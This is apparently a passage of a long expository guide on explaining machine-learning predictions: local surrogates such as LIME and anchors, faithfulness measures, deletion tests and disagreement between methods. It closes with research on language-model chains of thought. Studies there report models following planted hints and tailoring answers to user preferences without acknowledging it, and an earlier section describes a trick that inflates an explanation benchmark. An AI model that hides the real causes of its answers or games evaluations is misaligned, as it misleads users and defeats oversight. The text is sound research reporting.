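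*Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) concludes that surrogates are most reliable when the copies stay near the data and the model is almost linear in the neighbourhood. Several variants of LIME therefore try to generate realistic copies, for instance with a neural network that has learned how the features are related.

If income and postcode always change together in realistic copies, the surrogate can't show which of them the model uses. In the same way, a surrogate could attribute a risk score to race when the score depends only on age and criminal history. Changing one feature at a time separates their effects, though it may produce an unlikely person. An auditor looking for discrimination may prefer the unlikely copies, while an applicant who wants to know what to expect after a realistic change in her circumstances needs the realistic ones.

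People can also deliberately manipulate explanations based on altered copies of the input, so an explanation from someone with a stake in the outcome can mislead even when the method is sound.

### Variation between runs

Two runs of LIME can produce different explanations of the same prediction. *ABLE* (2025) counts this as a failure of stability, because a little noise in the instance or a new random seed should not change the explanation much.

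Poyiadzi and colleagues measured the variation on the crescents, this time with a neural network. They drew copies evenly from balls of many different radii, and at each radius fitted 500 surrogates to separate samples of 200 copies. As the radius grew, the surrogates agreed less with the network, and their accuracy varied slightly more from sample to sample. The coefficient of one feature changed from negative in small neighbourhoods to positive in large ones. The slope in the sine example also changed sign, but from positive to negative.

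Random variation and the effect of the radius need different cures. Garreau and von Luxburg show that in their setting the random error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so a hundred times as many copies make it about ten times smaller. Yao and colleagues describe the trade-off for local estimates in general. The bound on the squared error includes the terms

σ²/N + δ^(2α)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, N is the effective number of examples in the neighbourhood, δ is its radius, and α describes how smoothly the thing being estimated changes. A smaller δ reduces the second term but leaves fewer examples, which increases the first. Someone explaining a black box can often afford to query it more, and so reduce the first term without widening the neighbourhood.

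However, more queries won't fix a badly designed surrogate. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) reports that a new method with 100 copies had a lower error on four benchmarks than LIME with 100,000. The researchers attribute LIME's higher error to its failure to meet a constraint that their method imposes. They used their own measure of error, so the size of the advantage may be specific to that measure, but a thousandfold increase in copies evidently did little for LIME.

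Agreement between runs also does not show that an explanation is right. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) used LIME to explain a neural network's predictions of house prices in California. LIME's weights were almost identical between runs, with an average similarity of 0.999 out of 1. Yet the linear surrogates had an R² of only 0.297, so they missed about 70% of the variation in the network's predictions near the instance.

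### Explanations that state where they apply

Readers can't tell from a list of weights how far from the instance the weights still hold. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replaced the list with a rule whose conditions define where it applies. An anchor is a set of conditions that the instance meets and that are locally "sufficient" for the prediction, meaning that as long as they hold, changing the instance's other features almost never changes the prediction. For a refused applicant, the anchor might be "income under €1,500 a month and less than 2 years at this address".

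Two numbers describe an anchor. Its precision is the share of altered copies meeting the conditions for which the model makes the same prediction. Its coverage is the share of all inputs to which the conditions apply. *MAnchors* (2025) describes how the algorithm searches for a rule:

1. Start with a rule that has no conditions.
2. Make a set of candidate rules by adding each available condition in turn.
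3. Query the model on altered copies to estimate the precision and coverage of each candidate.
4. If any candidate is precise enough, return the one with the greatest coverage. Otherwise keep the most precise candidate and go back to step 2.

Each added condition tends to raise precision and reduce coverage, so the algorithm stops adding conditions once the rule is precise enough. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), a study of anchors for text, the required precision is 95% in practice. The default software looks for the shortest rule rather than the one with the greatest coverage, because coverage can take a lot of computation to calculate and shorter rules usually apply to more cases.

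In Ribeiro and colleagues' user study, people with anchors predicted the model's behaviour on new instances more precisely, and with less effort, than people with linear explanations or none. A stated scope ought to help with this task, because a reader whose case doesn't meet an anchor's conditions knows that the rule doesn't cover it. A list of weights includes no such conditions, so she could apply it to a case where it doesn't hold.

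Anchors still require a choice of neighbourhood, because a rule's precision depends on which copies the algorithm generates. Unrealistic copies can make a rule look more or less reliable than it is. Also, if the model refuses 96% of the copies whatever their features, even a condition that has no effect on the decision will pass a 95% precision threshold.

A sufficient condition also doesn't tell applicants what would get them accepted, which many of them want to know. When the applicant in the example reaches two years at her address, the rule stops applying, but the lender may still reject her. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, lists further limits. The method has to divide numerical features into bins, needs many queries, and may find no suitable rule if the required precision is too high or the model too complex.

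### Trading size against simplicity

Poyiadzi and colleagues describe a trade-off between a surrogate's complexity, its faithfulness and its coverage, by which they mean the size of the ball around the instance. In a smaller ball, a simpler surrogate can match the model equally well, or an equally simple one can match it better. On medical data about diabetes, linear surrogates with a given complexity penalty generally became more accurate as the radius shrank.

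An explanation of a tiny region is accurate but of little use, so they prefer the surrogate that covers the wider region when accuracy and simplicity are equal. A designer can fix two of the three properties (accuracy, simplicity and reach) and see what happens to the third. In the sine example, suppose the explanation must be a straight line and the reader accepts an error of 0.05. The best line stays within that limit for any h up to about 0.92, so there is a better reason to choose 0.92 than 0.5 or π. With a real model, an engineer could do the same by testing larger and larger radii on new copies.

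Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest letting users explore a range of radii. If income counts against the applicant at every reasonable radius, the lender can tell her so with some confidence. If the sign of income's weight changes with the radius, a single weight would be misleading, and she needs to know which range of radii her question concerns. Their experiments mostly use simple artificial data, and they didn't test whether people can use such a display.

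### Surrogates that can bend

Another way to cover a wider neighbourhood is to allow a surrogate that isn't a straight line. Shrestha and colleagues build theirs from hinges, which are functions such as max(0, x − t) that stay at zero up to a threshold t and then rise. Two hinges are enough to reproduce the clipped model, which rises only between −0.2 and 0.2:

f(x) = −1 + 5 · max(0, x + 0.2) − 5 · max(0, x − 0.2)

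This is exact for every x, and a reader who can follow it learns both that x matters and where.

Their method also samples differently, picking a random direction from the instance and then a distance. It generates fewer distant copies, to the same degree that LIME would have given them less weight. They borrowed this step from LEMON, an earlier method that combines it with a linear surrogate.

They tested the three methods on five datasets, three types of model and six widths. To measure the error, they drew 50,000 new copies in each neighbourhood and compared the surrogate's predictions with the model's. On average, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and the hinge method's was 65% lower. LEMON's surrogates are still linear, so most of the improvement came from better sampling, as Laugel and colleagues' results would suggest.

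LIME did worst at large widths. For a neural network on the breast cancer data, its error at the default width was 0.985, even though the predictions were probabilities between 0 and 1. A surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would have had an error of at most 0.5. The hinge method's error was 0.287 and LEMON's was 0.228, so the claim that the hinge method was best in every case is not quite right.

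Shrestha and colleagues say that hinges are about as interpretable as straight lines, but they didn't test this on people. They also combine the coefficients of all the hinges for a feature into one attribution. If they add them, the 5 and −5 in the clipped model cancel out, and the reader is told that x doesn't matter. They measure the faithfulness of the full surrogate, not of the single number the reader sees.

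Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use a neural decision tree, which replaces each yes-or-no threshold of an ordinary tree with a gradual transition. They compared it with linear and ordinary tree surrogates for explaining a large neural network on eight datasets. The last two columns of the table show how similar the explanations were across repeated runs.

| Dataset | R², linear | R², tree | R², neural tree | Similarity between runs, linear | Similarity between runs, neural tree |
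|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Ames house prices | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The neural tree was the most faithful on seven of the eight datasets. The linear surrogate was the most faithful on the eighth, Ames house prices, probably because the network was close to linear on that data and a tree has to approximate a slope in steps. No type of surrogate is always best, so an engineer should try the simplest one first and replace it only if it fits badly.

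On the digits, the neural tree's explanations varied much more between runs. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos say this does not make it worse, because a more flexible surrogate picks up subtle patterns in each sample, and the variety may help someone find a better explanation. That may be true for an engineer who runs the method many times, but a person who receives only one explanation could not tell that another run might have given different reasons.

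### Telling the reader

None of these methods finds the correct neighbourhood, because which one is correct depends on the question being asked. The explainer can, however, report the choice. Yao and colleagues propose that explanations of this type report at least the definition of the neighbourhood, the type of surrogate, the width or sampling settings, the local R², and how much the result changes with the random seed and with small changes to the input. For a method as a whole, they also want the share of test cases in which the local fit is acceptable.

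An engineer can use such a list directly. An applicant needs the same facts in terms of her own application, for example: "This explanation holds for monthly incomes within €300 of yours, if nothing else changes. In that range, it predicted our model's score to within 2 percentage points in 95% of the cases we checked." If she is considering a job that pays €1,000 more a month, she can see that she should ask for another explanation.

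## Measuring whether an explanation is faithful

A lender can claim that an explanation predicts its model's score "to within 2 percentage points" only if somebody has measured the difference between the prediction and the score. There are several ways to measure it, and an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

### Agreement on nearby inputs

The simplest test compares the surrogate's predictions with the model's on altered copies of the instance, preferably copies not used to fit the surrogate. Suppose a model rejects an applicant because her predicted probability of repayment is below 0.5. The table gives invented predictions for five altered copies of her application, all equally close to the original.

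| Copy | Model | Surrogate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.0081 |

Three common measures give the following results:

- **Accuracy** is the share of copies on which the model and the surrogate reach the same decision. Here it is 4 out of 5, or 80%.
- **Root mean squared error** is √(0.0085/5) = 0.041, or about 4 percentage points.
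- **R²** is 1 − 0.0085/0.0200 = 0.575, where 0.0200 is the sum of the squared differences between the model's predictions and their average, 0.46.

The surrogate is badly wrong only about the copy that the model approves, which is the one the applicant would most like to know about, and none of the three numbers shows this. A surrogate that always predicted 0.46 would also have an accuracy of 80%, and its root mean squared error would be 0.063, which doesn't look much worse. Only its R², which would be zero, would clearly show how poor it is.

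R² can mislead in the opposite direction when the model is almost flat. If all the predictions in the table were a hundred times closer to 0.46, R² would still be 0.575, although the errors would be too small to matter. Reporting R² together with the size of the error is therefore safer. Laugel and colleagues' local score instead checks whether the surrogate ranks nearby points correctly.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, give a general formula for this kind of error. For a finite set of copies, it is

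error = (Σ μ(z) · |f(z) − g(z)|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here μ(z) is the weight of copy z, the weights add up to 1, and p controls how much large errors count. With equal weights and p = 2, this is the root mean squared error. With p = 1, it is the average error, which is 0.026 in the example.

Zhang and colleagues also give an example of attributions that add up exactly for one patient but mislead a doctor about a similar one. A model recommends 4 units of insulin for a patient with three positive test results, and the explanation gives the results weights of 1, 1 and 2. A doctor would expect a recommendation of 2 units for a patient without the third result, but the model might recommend 3.

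### A close match that misses what matters

A surrogate can match a model closely and still miss what makes the model better than simpler ones. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions and, for comparison, a linear model to the actual costs.

| Model | R² against the network's predictions | R² against actual costs |
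|---|---|---|
| Neural network | – | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on actual costs | – | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate of the network | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's predictions, but it predicted actual costs worse than the ordinary linear model did. The network outperformed that model by capturing curved relationships and interactions, which no linear surrogate can represent.

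The gap between 0.78 and 0.67 is surprisingly large. If both linear models were the best possible fits to the data Eshbaugh scored them on, a linear correction to the network would remove 0.11 of the 0.13 of variation that the network failed to explain. A well-trained network should leave much less for a linear correction to fix, so the gap may usually be smaller.

Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices, using data from only the middle 80% of the income range, and found a related problem. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of about 0.65 both in that range and in the top 10% of incomes. But the surrogate predicted actual prices much worse than the network in the middle range and better in the top 10%. How closely the two matched therefore did not show which one to rely on.

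These surrogates are global, so the results don't measure how well LIME works. They also don't show that the surrogates were unfaithful. With an R² of 0.92, the insurance surrogate gives a fairly good picture of how the network behaves, but someone who uses it to learn what drives insurance costs could draw badly wrong conclusions.

### Recovering variables known to matter

If testers know which variables a model uses, they can check whether the explanation names them. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two readable types of classifier, sparse logistic regression and decision trees, on reviews of books and DVDs. They limited both to at most ten words for any one review, then measured recall:

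recall = (words the model used that the explanation names) / (all words the model used)

LIME's average recall was above 90% for both classifiers on both sets of reviews. Picking ten words at random from a review with 100 different words would give an average recall of 10%, so luck can't explain the result. On decision trees, the greedy method from the newsgroup experiment did substantially worse than a gradient-based method, because changing one word at a time often had no effect on the prediction.

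Recall does not penalize an explanation for including irrelevant words. If a tree used three words to classify a review, a ten-word explanation could include those three along with seven irrelevant words and still have a recall of 100%. Recall also ignores the weights, so an explanation could give every word a weight with the wrong sign and have the same recall.

The larger problem is that the test works only for models people can already read. Logistic regression is an especially easy case for LIME because it calculates its score as a weighted sum, just as a linear surrogate does. A recall of 90% on such models justifies rejecting methods that do worse, but it doesn't show that LIME would find the right words for a large neural network.

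### Deleting what an explanation names

For most complex models, nobody knows the true reasons for the predictions, and people can't identify them by looking at the explanations. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to evaluate explanations, that a strange explanation may come from a bad explanation method or a bad model. If a heatmap highlights the snow behind a husky, the method may have failed, or the classifier may really be using the snow.

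Testers can instead delete the parts of the input that the explanation names and query the model again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, define two scores for this. If r is the set of words the explanation names and x∖r is the text without them, the scores are

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x∖r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r)

where f gives the probability of the class the model originally predicted. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the model should lose confidence without the important words. Sufficiency should be low, because those words alone should lead to nearly the same prediction.

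In the earlier example, the classifier gave "I hate this movie" a 0.96 probability of being negative, and only 0.08 without "hate". An explanation that names "hate" therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0.88. If the classifier gives "hate" alone a 0.93 probability of being negative, the sufficiency is 0.03.

Attributions rank all the words instead of selecting some, so DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and average the results. They also score random rankings for comparison. The table shows their results for a classifier of film reviews and how well each method agreed with the words people marked as evidence (1 is perfect agreement).

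| Method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

The three real methods ranked in opposite orders on comprehensiveness and on agreement with people, which is a good reason to measure plausibility and faithfulness separately. However, LIME has an advantage in this test because it builds its explanations by deleting words. On two datasets of long documents, where the classifiers performed poorly, no method had a comprehensiveness above 0.05.

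Ribeiro and colleagues had used a deletion test in which the tester chose the words to remove instead of taking them from the explanation. They declared a random quarter of the words untrustworthy and called a prediction untrustworthy if removing those words changed it. A simulated user then tried to identify the trustworthy predictions from the explanations alone. LIME did better than three other methods on all four types of black box, including the random forest that used word embeddings. An explanation has to be right about words the tester chose, so it can't do well in this test just by naming words whose removal happens to have a large effect.

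### What deletion can miss

A deletion test can make a correct explanation look wrong. Suppose a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", and either word is enough for the model to call it negative. Deleting "awful" changes nothing, so an explanation that names only "awful" has a comprehensiveness of zero. But its sufficiency would be excellent, which is a reason to report both scores.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, describe another case, in which two sentences are identical except that one ends in "good" and the other in "bad". The model classifies the first as positive and the second as negative, and a correct explanation of each prediction identifies the last word. Deleting that word leaves the same text in both cases, so the model must give both the same class. One of the two predictions therefore stays the same, and its explanation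 appears to have failed even though it is correct.

Like a photograph with patches covered, the remaining text may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's confidence could fall because the text is damaged rather than because an important word is missing. An earlier method, Remove and Retrain, addresses this by retraining the model on data without the features the explanation names. It therefore measures the retrained model instead of the one that made the prediction, and DeYoung and colleagues kept the original model.

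A developer can exploit the difference between complete and altered texts. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds an algorithm that detects whether a text is complete or was altered by the benchmark. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations from 0.16 to 0.66. The comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words rose from 0.05 to 0.65, far above LIME's original score. The classifier's F1 score on complete texts stayed at 58.2. A high score on a deletion test is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness when it comes from a company that controls the model and knows how the test works.

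Ge and colleagues propose replacing the named features with other values instead of deleting them. If a model predicts that someone is a student and the explanation names the age group "10–16", the tester tries other age groups until the prediction changes. Their score is

(share of predictions that change) / (average distance between the original and the altered input)

If 80% of the predictions change and the average distance is 2, the score is 0.4. In tests on logistic regression, where the true weights are known, this score agreed better with the truth than existing measures did. The test changes feature values rather than removing them, but a new value can still be unrealistic in combination with the other features. An explanation that names more features gives the tester more ways to change the prediction, so the score fairly compares only explanations that name the same number of features.

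### How many measures there are

Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications with relevant measures and sorted the measures into 41 groups by similarity. They classify each group by the type of explanation it applies to, the context in which it evaluates the explanation and the quality it measures. The seven qualities are parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity (their term for faithfulness), continuity, consistency and efficiency. Because faithfulness is only one of the seven, an explanation method could do well on many of these measures just by being brief, stable and quick to compute.

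*XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, lists infidelity as a measure of faithfulness and max-sensitivity as a measure of robustness. A method that named the same three words for every text would be perfectly robust, since its explanations would never change, but they would almost never be faithful.

Other reviews use terms such as "faithfulness" and "correctness" for what seems to be much the same quality as fidelity, so a reader comparing two papers has to check the formulas. Dembinsky and colleagues include only measures that don't require human participants, but they still consider human studies the gold standard for finding out whether explanations help people.

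### When methods disagree

Many practitioners use several explanation methods and hope that they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods; 22 almost always used more than one to understand a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another.

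Almost all of them thought it made no sense to compare attribution values, because methods such as LIME and SHAP calculate different things. Instead, they compared the top features, their order and their signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these comparisons into six measures. Suppose one method ranks income (−), postcode (−) and age (−) as the top three features for an applicant, while another ranks postcode (−), income (−) and age (+).

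| Measure | What it calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that both methods name | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both name in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both name with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two orders | 0.5 |
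| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of features that both put in the same order | 2/3 |

Two explanations can agree completely by one measure and not at all by another, so a claim about how much explanation methods disagree means little unless it names the measure.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP called KernelSHAP, and four gradient-based methods. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for several defendants. Feature agreement was somewhat higher than most of the other measures, partly because the data has only seven features. Any two lists of five features must share at least three, and two random lists would have an average feature agreement of 0.71.

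On news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, agreement depended on which variables the methods ranked. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which both used superpixels, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that ranked individual pixels.

The researchers then showed pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions to about 25 practitioners and academic researchers. In 86% of the responses about explanations that disagreed, people either chose between them by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

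### Whether disagreement means that a method is wrong

Sarpong and Commey reply that many of these comparisons involve methods that measure different things, as the gradient and SHAP did for the clipped model. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output in the same variables, then comparing how each treats hidden features, before drawing conclusions from a disagreement.

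Krishna and colleagues' own results support this reply. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which both describe slopes, consistently agreed with each other. The two methods that describe contributions, Integrated Gradients and one that multiplies each slope by the feature's value, also agreed. The disagreements were between the two groups. But the reply doesn't help a practitioner whose software labels all four outputs "feature importance".

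Explanation methods can also disagree because they hide features differently. *GRANITE* (2026) describes a feature that enters a model only as 2x₄, with no interactions. If this feature is correlated with another one, methods that hide features independently give it a linear effect, while methods that account for the correlation add a second, curved effect. *GRANITE* looks for regions of the input space where the methods agree.

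*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less about them. This could make a model easier to work with, but explanations that agree aren't necessarily faithful. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) notes that methods can agree and all be wrong, and it treats strong disagreement as a warning not to rely on a single explanation without further checks.

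Explanations of different models can disagree even when each is faithful to its own model. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models on 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictive behaviour could have substantially different attributions. The attributions mostly agreed between models of the same type, but often disagreed between a tree-based model and a linear one. If an explanation method only queries the models, its attributions can differ only because the models' predictions differ on altered copies of the input.

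### Why the best explanation is so hard to find

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) prove that, by one reasonable standard, it is extremely hard for a program to find the most faithful short explanation of a neural network's prediction and prove that no better one exists.

One measure of faithfulness is relevance error. Suppose a lender approves an applicant and explains that her income is at least 65,000 and her debts are at most 30% of her income. If the lender refuses 2% of all applicants who meet both conditions, the relevance error is 0.02. For a linear explanation, the relevance error is the share of refusals among all applicants with the same weighted sum as hers.

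To find the best explanation, a program has to choose which features to use and then work out how the model treats everyone who matches on them. Both tasks are difficult. With 50 yes-or-no features, there are 2,118,760 ways to choose five. Each choice leaves the other 45 free to vary, which gives about 35 trillion possible applicants. Koriche and colleagues prove that no method can be expected to avoid this kind of work for every network. Even checking whether one explanation meets an exact threshold is very hard in general.

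This result concerns exact answers in the worst case. Some networks may still be easier to explain, and a tester can estimate the error by fixing the two conditions in the example, varying the other facts at random and counting the refusals. The anchors method estimates precision in much the same way.

Koriche and colleagues also show that the ordinary squared error over nearby copies, which is easy to estimate, limits the relevance error:

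relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ × squared error

Here k is the number of features in the explanation. Unlike LIME's σ, this σ grows as the copies cluster more closely around the instance. The squared error is scaled so that its maximum is 1 when the surrogate stays within the model's range. The explanation must match the model exactly at the instance. With five features and σ = 2, the multiplier is about 1.9, so if the squared error is 0.01, the relevance error is at most 0.019.

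The guarantee works in only one direction. An explanation may closely fit the people who match the applicant but fit everyone else badly, which gives it a high squared error despite a low relevance error. A tester who rejects every explanation with a high squared error will therefore reject some that would have served the applicant well.

### Showing readers the estimate

Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of how faithful an explanation is, but none of their three experiments with people tested this. Direct evidence on whether it helps seems scarce.

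A number alone may not help readers much. Dembinsky and colleagues cite research in which people trusted predictions more readily when they came with an explanation, often without examining it carefully. Such readers may also ignore an R² printed beside the explanation. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, few experienced people could say what the score on a chart represented, which suggests that other readers would misread the R².

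A warning in ordinary language may work better. The message about the bathrooms seemed to help in the apartment experiments, but it was about the apartment rather than the explanation, so it is only indirect evidence. A direct test would give people both faithful and unfaithful explanations, show half of the people the estimates, and measure whether that half relied less on the unfaithful explanations.

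The choice of measure would matter as much as the wording. For the five copies of the loan application, a lender could truthfully print "agrees with our model in 80% of similar cases" beside a surrogate that ignores the application.

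## Explanations of language-model outputs

A lender might replace its scoring program with a language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The model can give a reason for its decision that almost anyone can understand, such as "The applicant's income is too low for a loan of this size." But it produces that reason by predicting tokens, like everything else it writes, and it could write the same sentence even if the decision was based on the applicant's postcode.

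Researchers at Anthropic have developed a different kind of explanation, the attribution graph, which traces part of the calculation that led a model to produce a particular token. It is meant to describe the model's steps as well as its output. Reading one takes practice and a lot of time.

### Planting a hint in the question

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced a way to check whether this reasoning leaves out something that affected the answer. Turpin and colleagues added cues to the questions, for example by attributing an answer to an authority. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

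Young's version of the test has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The score is

(switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switched answers)

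The test works because the tester knows one cause of the answer in advance, which is rarely possible with a complex model. Ribeiro and colleagues did something similar when they chose which words to declare untrustworthy.

Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added six types of hint to questions from MMLU (academic and professional subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Young reports that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

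Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and it also depended on the hint.

| What the hint claimed | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
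| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on how the tester measures them. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's, perhaps because Young worded the hints more explicitly and counted more statements as acknowledgements. The rates in the table come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. When Young instead searched for key phrases and sent only the unclear cases to other models, the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. The search would count reasoning that merely repeats the professor's opinion as an acknowledgement, which probably explains much of the difference.

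Readers who see only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned it, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For the model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

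### Mentioning a cue and deciding to follow it

A model's reasoning can mention a cue without making clear that the cue will shape the answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) therefore used a stricter measure in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They told models about a user's preferences, such as political views, then asked for help with a question where those preferences might matter, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees. When an answer matched the user's preference, they checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to that preference.

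All 15 models they tested stated this decision more often when the preference was in the user's own message than when it came from a tool, such as one that retrieves the user's emails. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The models also stated it more often when a summary gave the preference explicitly than when they had to infer it from emails or browsing history. A user who had forgotten what was in those emails could easily mistake a tailored answer for an impartial one.

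Readers cannot assume that the reasoning behind a correct answer is faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers across the models and datasets it covers.

### Using the reasons to predict other answers

A hint test shows only whether the reasoning includes one planted cause. Counterfactual tests measure whether an explanation helps someone predict how the model will answer similar questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave models short descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. A second model, the predictor, saw the first model's answer and then predicted its answer to a similar case, once without the first model's explanation and once with it.

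They measured the benefit of the explanation as

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 84%, they remove a fifth of its errors, so the gain is 0.04/0.20, or 20%.

This method tests both of Ribeiro and colleagues' requirements. The predictor has to understand the explanation well enough to use it, and the explanation has to match the model's behaviour near the original case. Mayne and colleagues compare the method with LIME, but a LIME surrogate produces its own predictions, whereas the predictor has to work them out from a paragraph of text. A low gain could therefore mean that the explanation was unfaithful or just unclear.

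They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. The two cases in a pair usually differed in only one or two facts. Both came from the real data, so neither described an impossible person, as the cases LIME generates can. All 18 models' explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points.

Some of this benefit might come from general knowledge, since any informed outsider could say that chest pain matters in diagnosing heart disease. To check, the researchers also tried explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more, even when the other models were stronger, so its own explanations seem to contain some information specific to the model.

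However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it carried straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, and its explanation was that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would carry on again.

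All the predictors were language models, so the gains don't show how much a loan applicant would learn from the same text.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) applied counterfactual tests to mistakes and other odd behaviour that they had not planted. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, the model Gemma-3-27B said that a short piece of code returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. When an automated investigator renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. This is strong evidence that the names misled the model, although it doesn't show how.

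The researchers then trained models to write explanations like the ones these investigations had produced. The new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims about what would change the model's behaviour that were often wrong. Training a model to imitate explanations from careful investigations therefore doesn't guarantee that its own explanations are faithful.

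They also found no sign that models have special access to their own workings. When they trained two small models on data about the behaviour of one of them, the other learned to predict that behaviour just as well as the model itself did. This conflicts with Mayne and colleagues' interpretation of their own results, but the two experiments differ so much that neither settles the question.

### Whether incomplete reasons are still useful

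A common reply to the hint tests is that written reasoning can be informative without fully describing how the model reached its answer. Mayne and colleagues' results support this, since explanations with many omissions and some serious errors still made the models easier to predict.

A model's written reasoning may be especially informative when the model can't reach the answer without writing out the steps. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested this in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, using 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A simple hint stated the wrong answer, while a complex one required the model to work it out, for instance by doing arithmetic. The researchers measured how often a model followed a hint without acknowledging it, then subtracted how often it chose the same wrong answer with no hint.

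For simple hints, the result ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points, with GPT-5.5 the highest. For complex hints, it was close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but it almost always acknowledged this in its reasoning. A less encouraging explanation for part of the drop is that some models may have ignored the complex hints because they couldn't solve them. The experiment can't show how much of the drop this explains.

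The lender is therefore likely to see a long affordability calculation in the model's reasoning, but may not see the influence of a postcode. The model can react to a postcode without any calculation, as it can to a simple hint.

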